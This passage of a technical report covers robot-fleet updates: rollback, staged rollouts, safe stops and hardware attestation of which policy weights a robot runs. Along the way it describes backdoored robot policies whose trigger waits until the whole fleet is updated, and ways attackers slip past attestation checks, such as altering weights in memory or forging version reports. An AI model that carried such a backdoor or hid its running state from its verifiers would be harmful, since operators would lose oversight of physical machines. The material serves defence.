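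Small parts are harder to update safely. A cheap motor drive may have room for only one copy of its firmware, so a failed update can leave it without a working copy. For firmware changes that a robot can't undo, *Physical AI* advises preparing a recovery image, a complete copy of software known to work.

The order of installation matters too. The manifest for version 42 allows drive firmware 5.2.1 or 5.2.3, but suppose version 41 supports only 5.2.1. If the arm updated its drives to 5.2.3 first and version 42 then failed, it would return to version 41, which doesn't support the new drive firmware. The arm should therefore install version 42 and commit to it before updating the drives.

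### Robots that can't simply stop

A fixed arm can usually brake and switch off, but a walking humanoid falls if it loses power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, point out that ordinary machine-safety standards treat a machine without power as safe. A humanoid is safe only while it stands still and balances, so its program has to keep running after the stop command. The humanoid should therefore sit down or hang from a stand before its computer restarts for an update.

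Ding and colleagues at Siemens measured how long a Unitree G1 took to stop in a small work cell. The robot took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds, and the worst case was about 1.1 seconds including detection and radio messages. At a walking speed of one metre per second, a robot could travel about a metre in that time. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before stopping.

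Some movements can't end in a safe stop. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a stopping program for the G1 and tested it in a simulator from 179,650 starting positions taken from recorded human movement. The robot stopped upright in 96.4% of cases, and the failures were concentrated in fast or awkward movements. In a separate test with simulated walking, dancing and fighting, stops failed in 9 of 510 trials on the movements the system rated easiest and in all 30 trials on those it rated hardest. When a stop seems bound to fail, the system lets the robot fall and uses the motors only to resist movement, which can be less dangerous than forcing it to stay upright.

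This matters for updates because the stopping program works by sending speed commands to the robot's existing walking network. An update that retrains the walking network also changes the emergency stop, so the 96.4% no longer applies. New behaviour can also put the robot in positions from which the old stop works less well. When Long and colleagues trained the system on one kind of movement and tested it on another, the robot fell in 1.3% of cases. When they swapped the two kinds, it fell in 8.0%. A maker should repeat the stopping tests after every change to how a humanoid moves, even if the stop itself is unchanged.

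*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes keeping a robot in states from which it can stop reliably. That seems the right goal, but it means giving up some speed. There is also no finished standard to test against. In June 2026, an ISO committee was still reviewing a draft on industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced.

Robots that carry things have a similar problem even if they can't fall over. An arm that stops halfway through pouring acid leaves a tilted bottle, and one that stops while lifting a patient leaves the patient in the air. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers approve in advance a safe way to break off each action, then withdraw the robot's permission to continue at random moments and check that it follows the plan. The arm pouring acid, for example, might set the bottle upright before stopping.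 Makers need such plans if they want to replace a bad policy while robots are working.

### Returning to an old version, and blocking it

The second slot lets a robot go back to its previous version, while an anti-rollback counter stops it from loading old versions. Both are useful because the previous version may be the only one that works, but it may also contain a known security flaw. The Android Open Source Project warns that an attacker who gets in through an old, flawed version can gain permanent control of a device and disable its updates.

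The Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* handles the conflict with a security number in each release, separate from the version number. Call it *s*. The device stores a minimum, *m*, and loads a release only if

*s* ≥ *m*.

Suppose version 41 has *s* = 7, and version 42, which fixes a Bluetooth flaw, has *s* = 8. If the arm raised *m* to 8 as soon as it installed version 42, and version 42 then failed its self-test, the arm would have no working version it was allowed to load. Android therefore raises *m* only after the new slot has proved successful. For systems that let people return to an older version later, it suggests a more cautious rule, which sets *m* to the highest value that still lets every usable slot start. With 7 in one slot and 8 in the other, *m* stays at 7 until a newer version replaces version 41.

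A robot needs stronger proof than a successful start. A sensible rule would raise *m* to 8 only after the arm has worked for a set number of hours without a safety fault and the maker has signed a notice that version 42 completed its staged rollout.

| Time | Slot A | Slot B | Minimum *m* | Can the arm return to version 41? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | Version 41, *s* = 7 | Unused | 7 | It is running it |
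| After the self-test | Version 41, *s* = 7 | Version 42, *s* = 8 | 7 | Yes |
| After the rollout notice | Version 41, *s* = 7 | Version 42, *s* = 8 | 8 | No |

In the middle row, an attacker could still force the arm back to version 41 by cutting its power at every restart, then use the Bluetooth flaw. Attackers are also most likely to know about the flaw at this stage, because they can compare the two versions to see what the maker fixed. The maker can reduce the risk by having any arm that returns to version 41 keep Bluetooth off. If attackers are already using the flaw, it may be better to raise *m* straight after the self-test, even though the arm can then no longer return to version 41.

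Problems can also appear after *m* has risen. If version 42 starts to drop boxes on the twentieth day, the maker can't send the arms back to version 41. It has to sign a version 43 that combines the old weights with the Bluetooth fix. Because that combination is new, the maker should build and test it before releasing version 42. Android allows a separate counter for each part of the system, which would let a maker block old Bluetooth software without blocking old weights.

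A thief with enough signing keys could also mount a fast-forward attack by releasing a version with the highest security number the counter can hold. The installer should therefore reject any release that raises *s* by more than a small step. Some counters can run out even in normal use. If a chip burns one of its 64 fuses each time *s* rises, a maker that raised *s* every month would use them all in just over five years.

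Every rollback should be recorded. In *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026), the update system for a robot arm logs every upgrade, rejection and rollback with the old version, the new version and a reason. After an accident, investigators could use such a log to determine which policy was controlling the robot.

### A staged rollout in numbers

Rolling back to an old version helps only after something has gone wrong. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) compares two ways of handling regressions planted in a robot's skills. One tests each candidate first and rejects any that performs more than 10% worse. The other releases every candidate and restores the old version if performance falls by more than 15%. The planted faults reduced performance by 16% to 36%, so the test was almost certain to catch them and its success proves little.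 But the second method restored the old version only after the robot had used a bad one, and a staged rollout limits how many robots do so.

Suppose a maker sends version 42 to 100 of its 10,000 robots, and the new version has a fault that appears once per 2,000 robot-hours on average. If *N* robots work for *T* hours, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*NT*/2,000).

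After 24 hours, the 100 robots have worked 2,400 robot-hours, and *P* is about 70%. Reaching 95% takes about 6,000 robot-hours, or 60 hours of work per robot. If the robots work only eight hours a day, that takes seven and a half days. Without staging, the fault would occur about 120 times across the full fleet on the first day.

The maker can then widen the rollout, since more robots reveal rarer faults:

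| Robots running version 42 for 60 hours | Rarest fault with a 95% chance of appearing | Times the original fault would appear |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Once per 2,000 robot-hours | 3 |
| 1,000 | Once per 20,000 robot-hours | 30 |
| 10,000 | Once per 200,000 robot-hours | 300 |

Seeing a fault is easier than recognising that the update caused it. Suppose the old release, version 41, already had the same fault once per 4,000 robot-hours. In 6,000 robot-hours, the fault would occur 1.5 times on average with the old release and 3 times with the new one. But even if the update didn't change the fault rate, the fault would occur three or more times in about 19% of rollouts. *Physical AI* recommends keeping some robots on the old release for comparison, ideally in the same buildings and doing the same work.

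Health checks during a rollout also need to account for machines that were unhealthy before the update. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes a firmware rollout across data-centre computers that stopped automatically after six days because too many had restarted badly. The failing machines had already been stuck for hours, and the restart only exposed the problem. Vashishtha's team changed the check to exclude machines that were unhealthy beforehand, and finished the rollout nine days later. A robot maker should be more careful about excluding machines, because a robot that already had a loose camera may be the one on which new weights do most harm.

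An average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 95 of the 100 robots have a new gripper and 5 have an old one, and each robot used to drop 4 boxes per 1,000 hours. With version 42, each robot with a new gripper drops 3 and each with an old one drops 20. The average falls to 3.85, so the update looks like an improvement. The maker has to compare each hardware type separately and include enough robots of each type in the first stage to make that comparison.

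Websites can split their visitors between an old version and a new one on the same day. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) notes that a robot has only one body to command, and so tests the new version in a simulator running alongside the robot. A company with a single robot can't do a staged rollout in the usual sense, so it has to rely on tests, then on supervised work at low speed.

### Faults that a rollout misses

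The formula holds only if every hour of work has the same chance of revealing the fault, which isn't true of a fault tied to a date. If version 42 misreads the time when European clocks go forward on 28 March 2027, a rollout that ends in January won't reveal the fault, and every affected robot will fail at once in March. Adding robots to the first stage doesn't help, but the maker can set the clocks ahead on test robots and let them run through dates likely to cause faults.

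The first stage may miss a fault that occurs only in certain places, because few or none of the first robots may work there. Suppose a fault occurs once per 2,000 robot-hours in buildings with glass walls and never elsewhere, and 2% of the fleet works in such buildings. A random 100 robots would include about two of these. Together they would work 120 hours in the first stage, giving a 6% chance of seeing the fault. Choosing robots from many kinds of site is better than choosing them at random, but it works only for differences the maker knows about.

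Backdoors are the worst case for a staged rollout, because the attacker chooses when to show the trigger and can wait until the whole fleet has the update. A rollout with no faults is therefore no evidence that the update is safe. Leaving a few hundred robots on the previous version for some weeks helps, because they would keep working if a fault stopped all the updated robots. However, they would also go without any security fixes during that time.

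### The Jeep Wrangler 4xe update

The October 2025 Jeep update apparently installed without trouble, then cut drive power on the road. A two-slot system with only a start-up check would have marked the new slot as successful.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) contains the manufacturer's own chronology, and Bell (2025), in *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*, describes the first weekend:

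- **Friday 10 October.** Jeep sent out the update, and owners installed it by accepting a message on the screen.
- **Saturday 11 October.** After cancelling the update, Jeep sent an automatic one in the evening to restore the previous software.
- **Tuesday 14 October.** NHTSA telephoned the manufacturer, FCA US, to say it had received more than 200 complaints. Canada's regulator had 7. FCA US opened a safety investigation the same day.
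- **Wednesday 15 October.** The company counted 111 customer records, 69 field reports and 55 other service records that might relate to the fault. It knew of no accidents or injuries.
- **Thursday 16 October.** It decided that the cars had a safety defect, and filed the recall for 24,238 vehicles the next day.

The recall report says an "update to the backend policy" prevented further loss of power while engineers worked on a permanent repair. "Policy" here probably means a setting on the company's servers, not a learned program. It isn't clear whether this update was the same as Saturday's automatic one. The FCA US letter to owners, planned for late November, still said the final remedy wasn't available.

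Rolling back the update was the right decision for Jeep. *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes* (Hurd, 2025) reports that the rollback cured the fault and was safe because the update hadn't fixed anything critical. If the update had also fixed a security flaw, Jeep would have had to choose between a car that might lose power and one that attackers might control.

The repair still reached some owners late. Each car had to be switched on for at least ten minutes in a place with good mobile coverage, and some were already at the dealer's. A robot that keeps its old version in a second slot can go back to it without a connection. Because the release was on a Friday, the faults also appeared over a weekend, when some dealers didn't know the cause.

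A small first stage might not have helped much if Jeep had relied on complaints. About 200 complaints came from 24,238 cars. At that rate, if Jeep had updated 242 cars first, NHTSA would have received about two complaints in four days, and two owners reporting a loss of power might not have stood out. Automatic reports of every reset of the hybrid processor would have been a much better signal. But the unit that sends such reports had the faulty software, so the cars would have needed to store the reports and send them later.

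### A data file that crashed eight million computers

The security company CrowdStrike sends its customers two kinds of update. One contains program code and AI models for detecting attacks. In 2024 the company already released this kind in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other kind contains data specifying which suspicious behaviour the program should look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) stresses that this data is "not code", and the company did not release it in stages.

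On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released a new data file for Windows computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then, more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing the file protected computers that connected afterwards but did not fix those that had already crashed. About 99% of the affected program's installations were back online by 29 July.

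CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a file format that allowed for 21 input values when the program supplied only 20. Earlier files and the company's tests had accepted anything in the 21st place, so the program never had to read it. The new file required a particular value there, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. A checking tool had approved the file because the tool was also written for 21 values.

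CrowdStrike made the program check the length of the list, corrected the number of inputs and added tests for every value. It also began to test every new data file instead of only the first of each type. Data files now go to a small group first, then to successively larger ones, and CrowdStrike waits at each stage to collect reports. Customers can choose where and when to install them.

Installing in stages would have worked very well against this fault, because a computer with the new file crashed at the next routine message between programs. A first stage of just 100 computers would probably have revealed the fault within minutes, compared with 60 hours in the robot example.

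Robot makers could easily repeat the mistake with weights. A company may have strict rules for code and treat new weights as data that it can send to everyone overnight. But weights depend on the code around them, as LeRobot's change of joint angles showed. If a mismatch made the policy crash, the safety controller would have to stop thousands of moving robots. The result could be worse if the policy kept running on the wrong numbers.

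### When the old version or the key is suspect

All of this assumes that the previous version is trustworthy. After an attack it may not be. The attackers in the SolarWinds case had been inside the build system for months before anyone noticed, so several releases in a row were suspect. If the signing key is stolen, a valid signature no longer identifies the good ones. The maker then has to rebuild trust from the lowest layer:

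1. **Stop the rollout.** The maker freezes the update server and tells operators by telephone or another route that the attacker doesn't control. *Physical AI* also advises taking affected robots off the work schedule, so that they get no new tasks.
2. **Bring the robots to rest and isolate them.** Each robot finishes or safely abandons its task before anyone disconnects it. A robot whose policy runs in the cloud loses that policy when it loses the connection, so it needs a safe way to stop on its own.
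3. **Save the evidence.** Technicians copy logs and recordings, which may show a backdoor's trigger, before erasing anything.
4. **Start from a trusted recovery image.** This is a small program in storage that ordinary updates can't change, or one that a technician loads by cable. It should be able to check and install software but not move the robot.
5. **Replace the keys.** The robot gets new public keys before it reconnects, because otherwise the thief could reinstall the hostile version within the hour.
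6. **Reinstall everything.** This includes the motor drives and cameras, where an attacker might have hidden. The maker should rebuild the software on clean computers and choose weights from before the break-in.
7. **Recheck the calibration.** A reinstallation can erase a robot's own measurements, and an attacker may have altered them.
8. **Return to service.** The robot passes a physical test, and attestation confirms what it has loaded. The maker then brings robots back in stages, as it would for a new release.

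The seventh step matters even though calibration values aren't software, and people in a hurry will be tempted to skip it. If the shoulder's zero position is off by 1°, an arm with a reach of 80 centimetres misses its target by about 1.4 centimetres.

Recovery images also get old. A three-year-old image may contain the flaw that the attacker used, or may accept only a signature scheme that is no longer secure. Its security number may also be below the robot's minimum, in which case the robot will not load it. The maker therefore has to replace the image from time to time, under stricter rules than for ordinary releases. It should also practise the whole procedure on a few robots every year.

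Technicians may need to bypass the anti-rollback counter. On Android, unlocking a device sets the counters to zero, but someone has to be physically present, and the device erases its user data. A similar rule for robots would prevent an attacker from remotely resetting the counters of a whole fleet. It wouldn't stop a dishonest technician, so the robot should record each reset and show it to the operator.

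### Fleet-wide stop commands

The quickest way to limit the damage from a bad update is to stop every robot at once. The same speed and reach make the stop command attractive to an attacker, who could use it to close every warehouse that uses the robots without knowing anything about the policy. In a city, the stopped robots could block roads and the ambulances on them.

A false stop can also hurt people. If 10,000 humanoids got the command at once and stopped as reliably as in the test by Long and colleagues, about 360 would fail to stop upright. Robots doing ordinary warehouse work would probably fail less often, because they make fewer extreme movements than the people in those recordings. But even a few dozen falling humanoids could cause serious injuries.

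An attacker may be able to stop a robot without sending it a command. In the Siemens work cell, the G1 halts whenever it loses contact with the safety system. Ding and colleagues cut the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced stop every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is good design for a cell with a person at the open side, but it also lets anyone who jams the radio stop the robot. Signatures cannot prevent jamming, but a maker can limit its effect by making each site depend on its own local link rather than one distant server.

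For stops sent over the internet, the maker should require two people to sign any command that covers more than one site. Each command should name the robots it applies to, and it should expire within minutes so that an attacker can't record it and send it again months later. The maker should use different keys for stop commands and releases, so that someone who steals a key for one can't sign the other. Many emergencies need only a milder command, such as "finish this task and start no more", which is much less dangerous if an attacker sends it.

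These checks take time, and a ten-minute delay could be disastrous if a hostile policy is already hurting people. The person nearest the robot still needs a wired stop button, and a site supervisor should be able to stop that site without a second person's approval. The two-person rule then delays only a stop covering every site.

Restarting needs protection as well. In the Siemens cell, a person must acknowledge each stop before the robot moves again, which prevents an attacker from stopping robots and then starting them while someone is reaching in to help. But if a false alarm stops 10,000 robots, restarting them at two minutes each takes about 333 hours of work. An operator could let one person restart a group of robots, but only after checking that nobody is near any of them.

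## Proving which policy a robot is running

After sending an update, an operator will want to know which policy each robot has loaded. The easiest way is to query each robot's version number, but a program on the robot produces the response, and anyone who has taken over the robot can change that program. An attacker who blocked new firmware on a Unitree robot, as Makris warned, could make it report version 42 while it still ran version 41. A vehicle's RXSWIN has the same weakness.

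A robot's own report of its policy version is good enough to catch accidental errors, such as an update missed because the robot had no signal. Catching deliberately false reports requires attestation, in which hardware that the robot's ordinary software can't control signs evidence of which policy is running.

### Hashing each stage before it runs

Attestation starts from the root of trust, usually a small program built into the processor at the factory. In a process called measured boot, this program hashes the boot code and records the hash before running the code. The boot code does the same for the operating system, which does the same for the programs above it. An altered stage can't keep its hash out of the record, because the previous stage records the hash before the altered stage runs.

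The signature check at startup blocks software the maker hasn't signed, but it accepts any signed release, including an old one if the anti-rollback counter still allows it. Measured boot records hashes that show which release ran, though it doesn't block anything itself.

The hashes go into registers in a security chip, most often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Software can't write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only extend the register:

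new value = hash(old value, new measurement).

In a toy version, the register starts at 0, and each new value is the remainder after dividing 5 × (old value) + (new measurement) by 97. Suppose the hashes are 12 for the boot code, 40 for the operating system and 7 for the program that runs the policy. The register goes to 12, then 3, then 22. If the operating system is altered and its hash becomes 41, the register goes to 12, then 4, then 27, and the operator sees that something has changed.

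In the toy version, the altered operating system could bring the register back to 22 by recording a false hash of 2 for the policy program. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find a false hash that would do this. The register returns to its starting value only when the computer restarts, which also restarts the measurements.

A TPM can also hold a decryption key and release it only if its registers contain approved values, so that an altered computer can't open the file with the weights. *Secure and Lightweight Over-the-Air Software Update Distribution for Connected Vehicles* (Plappert and Fuchs, 2023) presents an update scheme for vehicles that is built around a TPM. A car's weaker computers can leave much of the checking to a shared security chip, but as with partial verification in Uptane, an attacker then gains more by taking over the central computer.

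### A signed answer to a fresh question

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, named the parties to attestation in RFC 9334 (2023). The *attester* is the device that produces evidence, here the robot. The *verifier* judges the evidence. The *relying party* acts on the verdict, and could be the warehouse program that hands out jobs. A check on the imaginary arm would run like this:

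1. The verifier sends the arm a random number that it has never used before.
2. The arm's security chip signs that number together with its register values, using a secret key that never leaves the chip.
3. The arm sends back the signed report and a log of every hash it recorded on the way up.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then recalculates the registers from the log.
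5. It compares each hash in the log with the reference values, which come from the signed release manifest.
6. It sends the result to the relying party.

Without the random number, an attacker could save a good report from Monday and send it again on Friday. A register holds only one combined value, so if that value is wrong, the log is needed to find the first incorrect entry.

A compromised arm could also pass the verifier's random number to a healthy arm and return the healthy arm's report as its own. To prevent this, the maker has to record at the factory which chip belongs to which robot, and the verifier has to check that the right chip signed the report. A technician who replaces a main board must update that record, or the verifier will reject the repaired robot's reports.

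Robots that travel between sites can carry the result with them, which the RFC calls the passport model. A delivery robot gets a signed result while it has a connection and shows it at the next warehouse, which needs only the verifier's public key to check it. These results should expire within hours.

The volume of work is small. If 10,000 robots report once an hour, the verifier handles about three reports a second.

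### Adding the weights

Measured boot was designed for programs, and on many computers it ends once the operating system has started. The policy's weights are a data file that an ordinary program opens later. A robot maker that measures nothing more can prove which program runs the policy, but can't prove which weights that program loaded.

To close this gap, the program that loads the weights has to hash them and extend a register with the result before using them. A policy with seven billion two-byte weights takes up 14 gigabytes. Hashing it at 2 gigabytes a second takes 7 seconds. If the storage is no faster than that, reading the file takes at least as long, so a robot that hashes on a separate processor core while it reads loses hardly any time. The same program should also measure the scaling values, the input processing and any adapters, since changing these can make identical weights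 produce different movements.

The loader must hash the copy it will use. If it hashes the file on disk and then reads the file again, an attacker can swap the file between the two reads.

Some robots convert the weights after installation to suit their own graphics processor, and the results can differ between two robots with the same release. As with compression, it is simpler for the maker to convert the weights once for each hardware type, so that each converted version has a reference value.

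### What robot computers support

Much of the necessary hardware is already on sale. Industrial PCs with Intel or AMD processors usually have a TPM. *SoK* gives NVIDIA's Jetson Orin modules as an example of the AI processors in humanoids. These modules support signed boot and can run a TPM as a protected program on the main processor. Cheaper controllers, such as those in motor drives, may check a signature at startup but often have no TPM.

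A robot may not use every security feature its processor supports. On a Jetson module, signed boot stays off until the robot's maker burns its own keys into the chip's fuses. The maker also has to build the step that hashes the weights. An operator who wants attestation should therefore ask for a sample report and check that it includes the hash of the weights, rather than rely on the processor's feature list.

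### Changes after the check

A valid attestation report from 8:00 shows what the robot had loaded by then, but not what is in its memory at 8:05.

Laflamme's UniBLEed attack took over software that was already running. If an attacker used that control to replace the policy file, the robot would measure the new file when it next loaded its weights, and the hash would not match. But if the attacker altered only the copy in memory, every recorded hash would still match. An attacker could install *FlipVLA*'s backdoor this way.

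The graphics processor reads the working copy of the weights from memory. On a Jetson module, it shares that memory with the main processor, so anyone with full control of the operating system can probably access the weights. A separate TPM cannot read this memory.

The robot can hash the working copy of the weights again, a little at a time. At 140 megabytes a second, hashing all 14 gigabytes would take 100 seconds and use about 7% of one processor core. This would miss many short attacks. If someone altered one small part of the weights for ten seconds and then restored it, the chance of catching the change would be about 10%. The checking program also has to run somewhere the operating system can't reach, because otherwise an attacker could give it a clean copy to hash.

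Researchers have tried to attest how a program runs as well as what was loaded. C-FLAT (2016), a prototype by Abera and colleagues, records the path a small controller's program takes through its code. The team tested it with a medical syringe pump. The recorded path can reveal that an attacker has made a genuine program jump to the wrong instruction. This method would be much less useful for a policy, because a typical neural network performs the same sequence of multiplications whatever its weights are.

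### Policies in the cloud and policies that keep learning

When a policy runs on a cloud server, as in the 96-robot experiment, the robot's own report covers only the program that sends images and receives movements. So the server has to be the attester, and the robot, as a relying party, should refuse movements from a server that can't prove what it has loaded.

Cloud companies sell a service for this called confidential computing. The processor runs a customer's software in encrypted memory, which is supposed to keep out even the company that owns the machine, and signs a report of what it loaded. Some of NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processors have a matching mode. The secret key for the server's connection to the robot should exist only inside the protected memory, and the matching public key should be in the signed report. Otherwise a different server could answer the robot after the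 check.

Three attacks from late 2026 show the limits of this protection. Two of them, Mior and Skyfall, let a cloud host read data from machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Mior also lets the host change those machines' memory and forge attestation reports. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes the third, DDRop, which works against both Intel's and AMD's systems. Someone who controls the server attaches a device called an interposer to its memory and feeds old encrypted data back to the processor. Confidential computing therefore defends well against a thief who takes over the robot maker's cloud account and loads a different policy, but less well against a dishonest cloud company or someone with access to its buildings.

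A policy that keeps learning has no fixed hash. In *SOP*, central computers produce the checkpoints, so the training system could sign each checkpoint's hash and send it to the verifier before any robot downloads the file. The verifier would need a long list of reference hashes, but each would identify one checkpoint exactly.

If a robot trains its own weights, nobody else has a copy from which to compute the expected hash. The verifier can still check the starting weights, the training program and the limits on how far training may move the weights. These checks show how the policy was trained but don't identify its current weights, so the robot also needs a safety controller whose software has a fixed hash. Alternatively, the robot can train a spare copy of the policy and send it to the maker to be tested and signed before it controls anything.

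### Proofs that don't rely on the hardware

Attestation requires trusting a chip, whereas a cryptographic proof of inference relies on mathematics. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it can supply a proof that those weights produced that answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says such proofs can expose a provider that quietly substitutes a cheaper model or an attacker who alters the output in transit.

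The cost is high. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives measurements for a language model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active at a time:

| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once per model |
| Proving | About 110 tokens (pieces of text) a second on one H100 graphics processor |
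| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |
| Overhead per graphics processor | About 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load tested |

A robot policy might run ten times a second. If the proof for each run were as large and as slow to check as the proof for a 1,024-token request, one robot would generate 188 megabytes of proofs every second, and checking one second of proofs would take nearly three minutes. Many policies are much smaller than this model and would take less work to prove, but still too much for a robot to wait for each proof before it moves.

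Checking a random sample later is more realistic. The robot or server would record a hash of every input and output, and an auditor would then demand proofs for one run in 10,000. An eight-hour shift at ten runs a second would require about 29 proofs, which would take one H100 roughly four and a half minutes. If a different policy had been in control for the whole shift, every sampled proof would fail. If it had been in control for 1% of the runs, the auditor would have about a 25% chance of catching it.

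FlashProve would also need adapting, because it proves the output of a language model and many robot policies compute their movements differently. A proof covers only the calculation, so it doesn't establish that the camera images were real or that the motors carried out the result. Proofs of inference seem most useful for cloud policies, where the robot's owner would otherwise have to rely on the server's hardware to check it.

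### What to do with 10,000 reports

A fleet operator rolls out version 42, which fixes a Bluetooth flaw, and a week later asks all 10,000 robots for reports. The results might look like this:

| Result | Robots | What the operator can conclude | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches version 42 | 9,412 | These robots loaded the approved files when they last started | Let them work, and check again at every restart |
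| No answer | 380 | Nothing about their present software | Give them no new jobs until they pass a check |
| Matches version 41 | 207 | These robots loaded a genuine old release with a known flaw | Find out why, restrict Bluetooth and update them |
| Unknown hash | 1 | Something on it isn't in the list of approved files | Bring it to rest, isolate it and save the log |

Robots that send no attestation report are the easiest to neglect, but an attacker who can't forge a good report would probably prefer no report to a bad one. If 300 of the 380 are in one warehouse whose internet connection has failed, the outage is probably the cause. The other 80 need individual attention, starting with any that still send ordinary status messages but ignore requests for attestation. A robot that has to keep working without a connection could carry an attestation result that is valid for a day. When the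 result expires, the robot would finish its task and park.

The operator can compare the 207 robots on version 41 with the rollout records. Perhaps the maker kept 150 of them on the old release, and 40 returned to it after version 42 failed its self-test. That leaves 17 unexplained. Their storage may be full, or someone may be blocking their updates, so a technician should inspect a few of them before the operator retries the update over the air.

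The right response to the robot with the unknown hash depends on where the first mismatch appears in the log. If only one of the three weights files doesn't match, genuine software measured that file, so the rest of the log is reliable. The operator can then use normal commands to stop the robot safely and copy the mismatched file for study. If the mismatch is in the boot code, every later entry is doubtful, because software that may be hostile wrote it. The operator should then assume that the robot may ignore commands, and send someone to stop it with the wired button.

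An unknown hash isn't proof of an attack. A failing storage chip can produce one by changing a single bit, and so can a test version that an engineer forgot to remove. If 600 robots showed the same unknown hash on the same morning, the most likely cause would be that a maker had shipped new camera firmware without adding its hash to the reference values. The operator should confirm this with the maker by telephone, because a hostile update sent through the maker's server would look the same.

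### Flaws in the root of trust

The chain of hashes depends on the first program measuring correctly. In 2026 researchers found several places where an attacker could bypass the earliest checks.

The flaw in Caliptra that Claude found is the most instructive, because it defeats attestation itself. Caliptra is a root of trust for data-centre chips and, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, defines functions that every device in a cloud platform should have. Anthropic's researchers described the bug hunt in *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published on 2 December. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-11835, which the Caliptra project had made public in August.

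OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) reproduces the project's description of the attack. During an update, Caliptra checks new firmware in a staging area of memory and then loads it into its own protected memory. It didn't check that the staging area was in the right place. An attacker who already controlled a neighbouring controller could point Caliptra to memory the attacker could still write to, wait for the check to pass and change the firmware before it was loaded. Attestation still reported the hash of the version that had passed the check, so the result would match the reference value.

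The project rates the flaw as medium, 5.7 out of 10, because the attacker must first compromise the controller. But another Caliptra flaw might help an attacker do that. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) describes a mistake that let altered controller firmware get past Caliptra's check during some updates. Both flaws affected version 2.1.0. Neither record mentions anyone combining them.

Antipov reports that the developers have fixed the first flaw, but the faulty code is in read-only memory, which normally can't be rewritten after a chip leaves the factory. A chip made with that code will probably keep it, so its owner has to rely on protecting the controller. The record lists version 2.1.1 as both affected and fixed, so a buyer should ask the supplier which code a chip contains. Few robots are likely to carry Caliptra, so the flaw is more relevant to the cloud servers that run policies for them.

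Expert review doesn't rule out such mistakes. NCC Group (2023) audited an earlier version of Caliptra, partly to ensure that nobody could bypass its firmware loading and validation, but the flaw arrived with a later version. Standard tools also tend to miss this type of bug because nothing crashes. In *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, Pogorelec (2026) reports on Anthropic's test with 21 known bugs of this type. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 by reading the code without hints, while automated testing with random inputs found none. The newer Mythos 5.2 found 15. Makers should expect more flaws like this to come to light, and attackers can use AI tools to look for them too.

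Two other discoveries concern the signature check at startup:

- **Boot firmware.** Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source code behind most server firmware, and warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) adds that it can bypass Secure Boot, the standard startup check on PCs and servers. Jetson modules also start with firmware based on EDK II, though that doesn't mean an attacker could use the flaw on them.
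- **Small controllers.** Espressif's *Security Advisory Concerning ECDSA Secure Boot Issue* (2026) covers four of the company's ESP32 chips. Their built-in code may accept an invalid signature because it doesn't properly check that the two numbers in the signature are within the allowed range. An attacker who can replace the firmware in the chip's storage could then run anything.

A robot's computer with flawed boot firmware still reports a hash that matches a reference value, because the maker released that firmware. The verifier therefore has to move the hash from "approved" to "outdated" as soon as a fix is available, and treat robots that report it like the ones on version 41.

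On the older security chips that Garrett describes, an attacker who broke a robot's P-256 attestation key could forge that robot's reports from anywhere, but not those of other robots. A maker choosing chips now should ask for a post-quantum attestation key.

### Physical access and privacy

Security chips in data centres are kept behind locked doors, but those in robots often aren't. *SoK* calls humanoids "perimeter-less assets" because they work in hospitals, factories and public places where anyone can walk up to them. A robot's owner can also keep it in a garage for a year and take it apart.

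If the TPM is a separate chip, it receives its measurements over wires on the circuit board. Someone with the right equipment can cut those wires and send the chip the expected hashes while the computer loads something else. A TPM inside the main processor avoids this, but physical attacks have also defeated PC security functions. The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026) reports an attack that bypasses the limit on PIN guesses on AMD and some Intel PCs, reducing the time needed to find a PIN from years to days. The attack doesn't forge reports, but it shows that these chips' protections weaken once an attacker has physical access to the machine.

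Physical attacks are slow because they must be carried out one robot at a time, so they are better suited to disguising one particular robot than to taking over a fleet. An attacker could also copy a key extracted from one robot into many fakes, though the verifier should detect it if the same robot appears to be in two cities at once.

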